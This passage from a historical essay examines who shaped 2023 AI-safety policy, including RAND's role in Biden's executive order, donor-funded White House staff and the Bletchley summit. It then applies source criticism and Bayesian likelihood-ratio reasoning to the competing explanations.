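Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 that RAND "apparently had an outsized role" in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Six of the ten footnotes supporting his account of RAND's role and connections cite Bordelon, so most of this part of the letter does not independently confirm Bordelon's reporting.

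Cruz also made one checkable claim, that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony of 19 September 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The order covers most of the same subjects but usually requires less than Alstott recommended.

| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Reports on clusters above a higher threshold; planned checks on foreign customers only |
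| Require security measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies report whatever measures they take |
| Require independent assessments, and hold back unsafe models | Companies report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No general safe harbour |
| Make gene-synthesis providers check their customers | Screening standards, enforced through federal research funding |
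| Screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Covered by the same standards |

The order did not include a power to hold back unsafe models, which would have mattered most to developers. Alstott's testimony is also poor evidence of influence because he gave it less than six weeks before Biden signed, when the drafting must have been well advanced. If he was already helping the White House, he may have been recommending to Congress what he knew or hoped the order would contain. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because it came much earlier.

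Some of what Cruz wrote about RAND's connections was wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune began with Facebook. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although VentureBeat had reported in December 2023 that Matheny's term would end that month. Matheny's role as a trustee is still relevant because he held it while the White House was finishing the order, and Anthropic was one of the companies the order would cover. That is a potential conflict of interest, though Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested. A company that wanted lighter rules would also have gained little from Matheny's proposals.

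In much of the rest of the letter, Cruz accused RAND of helping the government censor social media, citing its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security to study misinformation. Those contracts have no clear bearing on rules about training runs and model weights. Cruz was writing less than two months before a presidential election and repeatedly called the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, the "AI Czar".

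Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order, and to identify staff paid by another organisation. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). Full answers to these questions would be stronger evidence than anything in his letter.

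### The secondment law and the records of 2026

Cruz had opened a related inquiry that July. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend employees to federal agencies, sometimes while still paying them. Cruz said in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, that he had asked four agencies whether they had used the act to staff their work on the order.

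The release's title refers to "Big Tech", but the two funders he named, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, were individuals who had made fortunes in technology. He noted that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and inferred that they must have borrowed staff. Existing employees could also have done much of the work. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee also published, he again relied on Bordelon, this time on the Horizon article.

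The release also cites a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council. If that is right, people he supported worked closer to the drafters than the Horizon article had suggested. Cruz gave no names or starting dates, so the claim does not show that any of them were there in 2023. Researchers cannot easily look up such staff loans either. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the government's personnel office "does not know how often the program is being used".

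In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details of one secondment, based on records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and used the law to bring Ben Buchanan there from the Georgetown centre, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month.

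These records prove that Matheny recruited a former colleague from a centre that depended on Open Philanthropy. They also weaken the suggestion that the donor paid for a White House post, since taxpayers covered the cost. The newspaper's headline, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, goes further than the documents, which concern hiring. The policy discussed in the article is the limits on chip exports, and the newspaper cites Semafor for Buchanan's part in them. Further down, it acknowledges that ties to the centre do not mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

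The records are not about the reporting rules either. Matheny had left the White House sixteen months before Biden signed the order. The records do show a likely line of contact, because Matheny had hired Buchanan, who was still at the White House in 2023 when Matheny was proposing those rules from RAND. But the newspaper reported no messages between the two about the order.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He said that Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. Together with his statement that he was accountable only to the president and senior staff, this answers the charge that he served a donor, but not the subtler concern that a funder can affect policy by building up the centres from which governments recruit. Matheny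 had made a similar point in 2017, when, according to Fox News, he told an effective altruism audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". The speech is good evidence that he wanted like-minded people in such posts, but it cannot show what any of them changed.

### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had supported government staff in a similar way. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarises Politico's reporting that his philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. The venture had similar arrangements for others there. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from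 a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

Schmidt also had a financial interest in federal policy through his investments in AI companies, including Rebellion Defense, which sells to the military. But he wanted faster development and competition with China. After his national security commission ended, he funded a successor group that published a post calling protective AI regulation "virtue signaling". Winters's organisation campaigns for such regulation and had reason to judge him harshly, but its opinion does not affect whether the payments were made.

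Wealthy people with quite different aims therefore paid for staff in or near the same White House. This means that donor-funded staff alone cannot explain why policy moved towards a focus on catastrophic risk, though it does not make either arrangement acceptable.

### What would show that RAND changed the order

Successive drafts of the order would be the best evidence. If the reporting rule was missing from one draft and appeared in the next in RAND's words, RAND's help probably mattered a great deal. If officials had already written the rule before they contacted RAND, RAND may have supplied only the details. Emails showing who first asked whom would also help. So would testimony from the drafters, preferably separate accounts from people who disagreed at the time.

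Those drafters had other advisers. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, says Biden had put Reed in charge of AI strategy. In the spring of 2023, Reed met with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues. Profiles tend to credit their subjects, but Reed's role is a reason not to assume that RAND was the drafters' only adviser.

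Without RAND, the White House would still have had plenty of advice to supervise powerful models. Its science office asked for public advice in May 2023, and that July *Response to OSTP* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggested measures for frontier systems. Sam Altman had already appeared in Congress and called for licences, and a researcher quoted by CNAS (2023) thought his ideas were consistent with what other experts were saying.

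Without RAND, the Biden administration might not have chosen the same method. LawAI lists the Defense Production Act first among existing powers the government could use, which suggests that lawyers looking for a way to act without Congress would have found it, although LawAI was writing after Biden had used the Act. We think RAND probably affected the legal basis and the training threshold, but we see much less reason to believe that the order would have ignored powerful models without RAND.

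Even if RAND had not been involved, Open Philanthropy might have influenced the executive order. Bordelon told Schreckinger that RAND was "just one piece of a broader machine". If so, another group funded by Open Philanthropy might have made a similar proposal. A historian would have to ask separately what RAND and Open Philanthropy each changed.

### What the documents leave out

A freedom-of-information request can produce only the kinds of records it asks for, and those the Washington Examiner obtained were about hiring. The White House science office has to answer such requests, but the National Security Council does not. Agencies can also withhold the papers most likely to settle the question, drafts and internal advice, for 25 years. RAND is a private organisation, so outsiders can get its correspondence through these requests only if an agency kept a copy.

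Even bodies that the law covers may resist complying with it. A court ordered Schmidt's commission to open its meetings and records only after Winters's organisation sued. The government still withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure.

Officials and advisers also settle things by telephone or in person without leaving a note, particularly if they worry that a document will spread.

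Leaks have a different bias. Whoever gave Bordelon the recording probably shared the worries employees voiced on it. If White House staff ever met to reject a RAND draft, nobody present would have had much reason to leak a recording of it.

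## How to weigh conflicting explanations

Many of the drafts, emails and meeting notes that could settle what happened in 2023 are still closed. Historians therefore have to rely heavily on statements by people who had something to gain, and those statements often conflict. To weigh them, historians can draw on two traditions. The first is source criticism, which the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos set out in their handbook *Introduction to the Study of History*, first published in 1898. The second is process tracing, the study of causes within a single case, which political scientists use when they cannot run experiments. In *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, Fairfield and Charman (2022) compare the researcher to a detective who gathers clues from archives, interviews and news reports to work out "whodunnit".

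Together, the two traditions suggest splitting a story into separate claims and asking, for each claim, how the source could know it and what the source would have said if it were false. They also suggest checking whether several reports go back to one person and looking for statements that harm the speaker. The last step is to compare what rival explanations would lead a reader to expect.

### Taking one claim apart

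Sebastian Mallaby states that the idea for the Bletchley Park summit came from Demis Hassabis. This suggests at least three things: that Hassabis proposed a summit to the British government, that he did so before officials had thought of one, and that Rishi Sunak held it because of him. A historian could confirm the first without learning anything about the third. Langlois and Seignobos recommend breaking up whole documents into separate claims like this, because a single sentence often contains some claims worth accepting and others worth rejecting.

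Hassabis could remember whether he proposed a summit. He could know whether officials had already thought of it only if they told him, and he could only infer Sunak's reasons. Mallaby was probably one step further away. For a second-hand statement, the handbook recommends examining the informant instead of the writer, then the informant's informant, and so on back to someone who saw the event. It acknowledges that a statement usually can't be traced that far.

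They also put great weight on when a witness recorded something, and tell historians to distrust memoirs written years later. Hassabis's "wartime" remark passes this test, but Mallaby made the claim about the summit only after the summit had become famous. In interviews, a question can also suggest the form of its answer. Anyone asked whose idea the summit was will tend to name one person, even if several people had it.

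Hassabis's statement that he was first is only weak evidence that he was, because he might have said so either way. The House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in 2018, and several people may have had the same idea in 2023. Someone who suggested it that May could honestly believe that he had started it.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, make this reasoning more precise by treating the evidence as the fact that a particular source made a statement, not as the content of the statement. In their example, a president's adviser says that Congress accepted a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. If that is what happened, the adviser has little reason to lie. If the president's chief of staff instead bribed members of Congress, the adviser has a strong reason to tell the same story. A researcher therefore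 can't give the adviser a single score for honesty, because the motive to lie depends on whether the bribery happened.

Tracing accounts of how the summit began to their sources reduces the number that can be counted as independent. Ritchie and colleagues took their version from Politico, so those two accounts count as one. Mallaby's may be a second, or it may come from the same executives. Langlois and Seignobos put the burden of proof on anyone who says that two reports are independent. They also note that separate observers never notice all the same details. A few points of agreement between otherwise different accounts are therefore stronger evidence than a perfect match, which suggests copying.

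A Downing Street official who had planned the summit and conceded that Hassabis thought of it first would be a much better witness. But statements against interest can mislead too. *Introduction to the Study of History* treats Charles IX of France's claim that he organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572 as a false boast, though it sounds like a confession. A similar problem arises when laboratory heads warn that their own technology could kill everyone. The warning looks like an admission, but Karen Hao thinks it also makes the companies look all-powerful. A historian has to know whom the speaker wanted to impress before giving an apparent admission extra weight.

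TIME's account seems to contradict Mallaby's because it has Britain already planning a summit when Sunak met the executives on 24 May. The handbook warns against splitting the difference in such cases, since a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one is still wrong. It is better to check first whether both accounts describe the same moment, and these two may not.

Another reason for caution about TIME's scene is that some of its events may have happened on different days. TIME's sources put Sunak's warning, the promise of early access, the invitation and the question about the extinction statement in one meeting. Langlois and Seignobos distrust narratives in which the author gathers separate events into one dramatic moment.

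### The arithmetic

Probability theory gives a rule for changing one's mind by the right amount. The prior odds express how believable a claim was before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a foundation tells its donors that its grants changed a law. Assume, for illustration, that it would say so with a probability of 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, because foundations like to report success. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. A reader who had given the claim a 50% chance should now give it 60%.

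Now suppose the foundation tells the same donors that a famous grant achieved nothing. If the grant did achieve nothing, the foundation might admit it with a probability of only 0.3. If the grant achieved something, the foundation would almost never say this, perhaps with a probability of 0.03. The admission is ten times as likely if it is true, so the same reader should move from 50% to about 91% confidence that the grant achieved nothing.

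The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If two reporters each supply evidence with a ratio of 3, and they neither relied on each other nor shared a source, the combined ratio is 9. If the second reporter copied the first, the second article would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the combined ratio stays at 3. If the second reporter also made one quick phone call, the combined ratio might rise to 3.3.

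| Evidence (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving statement | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Two reports with a shared origin | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| Two independent reports | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| Statement against interest | 10 | 91% | 71% |

The same rule applies to omissions. The White House summary of the meeting on 4 May 2023 did not mention extinction. If nobody had raised the subject, the summary would certainly have omitted it. If somebody had, the summary might still have omitted it, say with a probability of 0.6. The omission is therefore evidence that nobody raised extinction, but with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

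The last two columns of the table differ because the reader's starting point matters. Fairfield and Charman allow researchers to justify their own prior odds, treat all the explanations as equally likely, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds. The last option suits the history of AI policy, where readers start with very different views. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, by Marc Andreessen, who regards regulation as a threat to progress, and by DAIR, which puts the needs of marginalised communities first. A reader who agrees with the institute will easily believe that officials saw a real danger in 2023, while one who agrees with Andreessen will probably suspect another explanation. They could still agree on how much a particular document should change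 the odds.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the 0.6 or the 0.03 above. A critic could choose other figures and get a different result, and the decimals make a guess look like a finding. Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. In physics, a theory and a description of the instrument can determine the probability of each reading, but nothing comparable exists for an interview with a finance minister. They accept that numbers may disguise vague judgements with "false precision", and that giving a range instead of one figure only moves the guesswork elsewhere.

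Their defence is that the numbers help people find out why they disagree. Two historians may differ about how plausible an explanation was to begin with, about a source's motives or about one particular document, and writing down a ratio for each piece of evidence shows where they differ. Repeating the calculation with a sceptic's figures then shows whether the conclusion still holds. In a later symposium on their book, they added that scholars who decide whether two middling pieces of evidence outweigh one strong piece are already quantifying, at least implicitly.

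Other political scientists remain divided over the method. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) critically evaluates it, and *Understanding Bayesianism* (Fairfield 2021, with Andrew Bennett and Andrew Charman) replies to doubts about how to carry it out and whether it is worth the trouble. One worry was that the number of comparisons would grow unmanageably as researchers added explanations. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) answers that each new explanation needs only one more comparison for each piece of evidence, because two explanations that have each been compared with a third do not need to be compared with each other.

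Fairfield and Charman convert the ratios into decibels, the unit for loudness, by multiplying their base-10 logarithms by ten. A ratio of 10 becomes 10 decibels, and the self-serving statement's 1.5 becomes about 1.8, less than the smallest change in volume people normally notice. They suggest reserving the word "decisive" for evidence of about 30 decibels, or a ratio of 1,000, which is far more than even the foundation's admission of failure provides.

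Their defence works better for a single claim than for many combined. If ten independent self-serving statements each had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 58, which looks like strong proof. If each had a ratio of 1.2, an equally reasonable guess, the combined ratio would be about 6. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that small changes may reverse the result when the evidence points in different directions. The method is also slow. Their formal analysis of a single Chilean tax reform took more space than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

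For 2023, the arithmetic is useful for comparing kinds of evidence, but a final percentage for each of the five explanations would rest on dozens of guesses about sources that may have copied one another.

### Explanations that share causes

The rule requires rival explanations that can't all be true. The five explanations of 2023 don't meet that condition as they stand. Bennett illustrates a solution with a car engine, which needs fuel, oxygen, a spark and compression. If it won't run, the cause may be a dirty spark plug and a partly clogged fuel line, or a clogged fuel line and poor compression. These diagnoses overlap but are still rivals, because each implies a different repair.

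Explanations of the 2023 turn can be combined in the same way. Perhaps ChatGPT and GPT-4 made officials look again at catastrophic risk, and they then adopted proposals that advocates had ready. Perhaps company heads instead steered them towards measures the companies could accept, or officials worked out most of the response themselves after listening to everyone. All three versions include the technology, but they would leave different traces in government files. If advocates supplied the content, officials' papers from before the May meetings should contain the advocates' proposals. If company heads steered officials, the files should show changes that follow the companies' requests. If officials worked out most of the response themselves, their own analysis should appear before either.

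It makes more sense to ask what would have been different without each cause than to ask what share of the credit each deserves. The question about shares may have no answer. An engine needs both fuel and a spark to run, so nobody can say that the fuel contributed 60%. The same is true of ChatGPT and the advocates if the government needed both a shock and a ready proposal before it would act.

Donors could have played a part in any of the three versions, since a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy could have drafted a memo for an official who was already worried. The versions conflict only in their stronger claims. For example, Sunak cannot have decided to act before the executives arrived if he was indifferent until they persuaded him. Similarly, donor-funded staff were not indispensable if other officials would have written much the same rules without them.

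### Timing

A cause that stays the same cannot by itself explain a sudden change. In 2005, for example, Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mainly benefited the rich. Fairfield argued that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages cooperation. But members of the governing coalition told Fairfield they had considered the measure in several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted. The party system had not changed over that period, so Fairfield and Charman judged that this evidence favoured her explanation over that rival by 1,000 to 1.

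Another rival explanation did better. Under this explanation, the right's wealthy supporters had gradually come to own fewer of the assets that qualified for the subsidy, so they had less reason to defend it. This slow decline could have reached a tipping point in 2005, but it could also have reached one in some other year, so the same evidence favoured Fairfield's explanation over this one by only about 2 to 1.

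The simplest explanation based on advocates resembles the one based on Chile's party system. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI, in 2014, and the Lords committee met Cambridge academics who worked on the subject well before ChatGPT. If steady advocacy were enough, policy should have changed sooner. The explanation based on donors is more like the one based on declining assets. Open Philanthropy had supported the Georgetown technology centre since 2019 and the Horizon programme since January 2022, so the number of sympathetic people in useful posts was growing. That number could have become large enough to matter in 2023, but its growth doesn't explain why this would happen in that year rather than another.

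Advocates also did something new in the spring of 2023, when they organised the pause letter and the extinction statement. This explanation fits the dates much better. But the pause letter was a reaction to GPT-4, which it named, so the technology is still part of the cause.

ChatGPT alone isn't a sufficient explanation either, because British ministers published their light-touch white paper four months after its release. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had promised the paper for 2022 and had set out most of its approach that July, and governments seldom rewrite such a document at the last moment. But the paper discusses models like ChatGPT, so ministers had noticed the technology and not changed their policy.

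The few weeks in which the taskforce changed direction are the most revealing. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government spoke from the start of making Britain a standard bearer for AI safety, but safety became the taskforce's main purpose only that summer. The prime minister, the governing party, the budget, Sunak's Silicon Valley connections and his need for economic growth all stayed the same. His connections and the need for growth may have made him receptive, but they can't explain why the purpose changed.

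Ian Hogarth's essay, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the meetings with laboratory heads and the extinction statement all fall between mid-April and the end of May, so the dates alone cannot identify the cause. They fit well with companies lobbying a reluctant prime minister, but also with a worried prime minister sending for the companies. Executives would have visited Downing Street in either case, so the visit has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to favour either explanation.

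Officials' judgement doesn't explain the timing either. Ministers could have reassessed the risk in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, or in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. An explanation that credits their judgement must also include what prompted them to reassess the risk in 2023.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

ChatGPT was available in Britain, the United States and much of the European Union at the same time, and in 2023 all three began to give special attention to the most powerful models. That June, the European Parliament added general-purpose systems to the EU's draft AI Act and required many of their developers to be open with the firms that build on them. Ritchie and colleagues describe how negotiators later added a category for models that might pose "systemic risk", initially defined as those trained with more than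 10²⁵ operations. The Act passed in March 2024. The simplest explanation for three governments moving in the same direction within a year is something that affected all of them, as the new models did.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the amendments of June 2023 were mostly about transparency, so they are better evidence of interest in powerful models than of fear of catastrophe. Second, the three governments influenced one another, dealt with many of the same companies, and all signed the Bletchley declaration. Langlois and Seignobos warn that witnesses who worked under the same influences are not fully independent. The same is true of governments, so these three cases are weaker evidence than three separate ones would be.

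The EU put duties on developers into a statute, Biden imposed reporting under an existing law, and Britain held a summit and set up a testing body. The technology doesn't explain these differences. Each seems to have used what was already available. The European Parliament could amend a bill already before it, Biden could sign an order without waiting for Congress, and Sunak's government had presented light regulation as a benefit of Brexit.

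The theory that companies were behind the new attention fits events in Britain better than events in the EU. British ministers met the laboratory heads and imposed no binding rules on them, as the theory would predict. The EU imposed legal duties on the same companies. If they promoted the subject everywhere to get convenient rules, they failed badly in one of their largest markets. They may still have influenced the British response, and they may have softened the European one.

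Donor-funded staff were probably not necessary for a government to act, since the best-documented placements were in Washington, yet the EU adopted stricter rules. The staff may still have influenced what Washington did, and RAND's early proposal of the reporting rule is better evidence of that than any comparison between countries. Advocates could also lobby in Brussels. Both the EU and the United States chose to identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training, though the American threshold was ten times higher. They may have got the idea from the same researchers, or they may have reached it separately, because computing power is one of the few things a regulator can measure before a model is finished.

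### Records from the years of neglect

Papers from the time are the most useful evidence for the earlier period. Langlois and Seignobos hold that a document always proves one thing, that somebody had the idea it expresses. The passage on superintelligence in the 2018 Lords report is therefore close to decisive evidence that the peers had heard of the danger.

The passage is weaker evidence of why the peers dismissed the idea of machines taking over. Perhaps the systems of 2018 were too limited to worry anyone, or perhaps the peers accepted the opinion of experts they trusted. The passage is consistent with both explanations. The committee also had to write for its readers, and would have risked ridicule by discussing machines taking over at length. Some members may have been more worried than the report shows, so private letters and minutes would be better evidence of their reasons.

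Other British papers fit the same pattern. In 2016 a House of Commons committee expressed concern about biased systems and recommended further study before any regulation. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". The instruction doesn't mention catastrophe, but a regulator would probably have counted extinction as a hypothetical risk. Yet ten months earlier, ministers had said in the National AI Strategy that they took the long-term danger seriously.

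These records show that the peers met some advocates, which counts against the idea that advocates had no access. They are consistent with the narrower claim that advocates had access but failed to persuade. They contain little about the companies. The Lords committee visited DeepMind, so a note of what DeepMind's staff told the peers about long-term risk would help to show whether a leading developer kept quiet about the subject when it could have raised it.

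Comparing governments also helps explain why they neglected catastrophic risk. Ritchie and colleagues emphasise the British preference for light regulation, but the EU, which was readier to regulate from 2018 onwards, also concentrated on data protection, digital rights and ethics. A dislike of regulation therefore can't be the whole reason. American officials were preoccupied with China. Neglect in three places with such different politics suggests a shared reason. The most likely one is that most of the people officials trusted thought the danger was remote.

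### Why a motive is not enough to dismiss a source

If historians of 2023 ignored everyone with a stake in the story, they would be left with only some official papers, whose authors had interests too, and the opinions of people who weren't there. They would lose Ben Buchanan, Mallaby's conversations with Hassabis, Ritchie and colleagues, and probably TIME's two unnamed sources, as well as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, David Sacks and most other critics. *Introduction to the Study of History* describes an ideal observer who has no practical interest in the result and writes everything down at once, but adds that no document's author fully meets this standard.

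The rule also conflates why somebody said something with whether it is true. A statement may be true even when a motive explains why somebody made it. The motive raises the probability that the source would make the statement even if it were false, which lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, where the statement is not evidence either way. It doesn't lower the ratio below 1, which would require the source to be more likely to make the statement when it is false than when it is true. Critics who treat an interested person's word as evidence for the opposite are assuming a ratio below 1, usually without giving a reason.

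A motive rarely affects everything a source says. An official who exaggerates their own part in a meeting has little reason to misstate the date or who else attended. Langlois and Seignobos observe that even a false story needs a framework of true facts, and that historians can often rely on details that did not matter to the author. People are also less likely to lie when others can easily catch them. Bordelon's critical sources may have wanted to embarrass Open Philanthropy, but readers could easily check the list of fellows in his article against Horizon's website.

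A person's interest is also harder to identify than it looks. The handbook tells historians to ask what the author believed his interest to be, not what their own would have been in his place, and which of the groups he belonged to he cared about most. A reader who knew only that Jason Matheny was a trustee at Anthropic would expect him to oppose burdens on the company, but he proposed rules that would have covered it.

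Finally, if readers ignore every source they distrust, critics and supporters of the companies will both keep the opinions they started with. Sources with a stake in the dispute are often most useful when their interests conflict, because readers can check one against another. A reader who rejected both Keach Hagey's book and Hao's would lose that chance.
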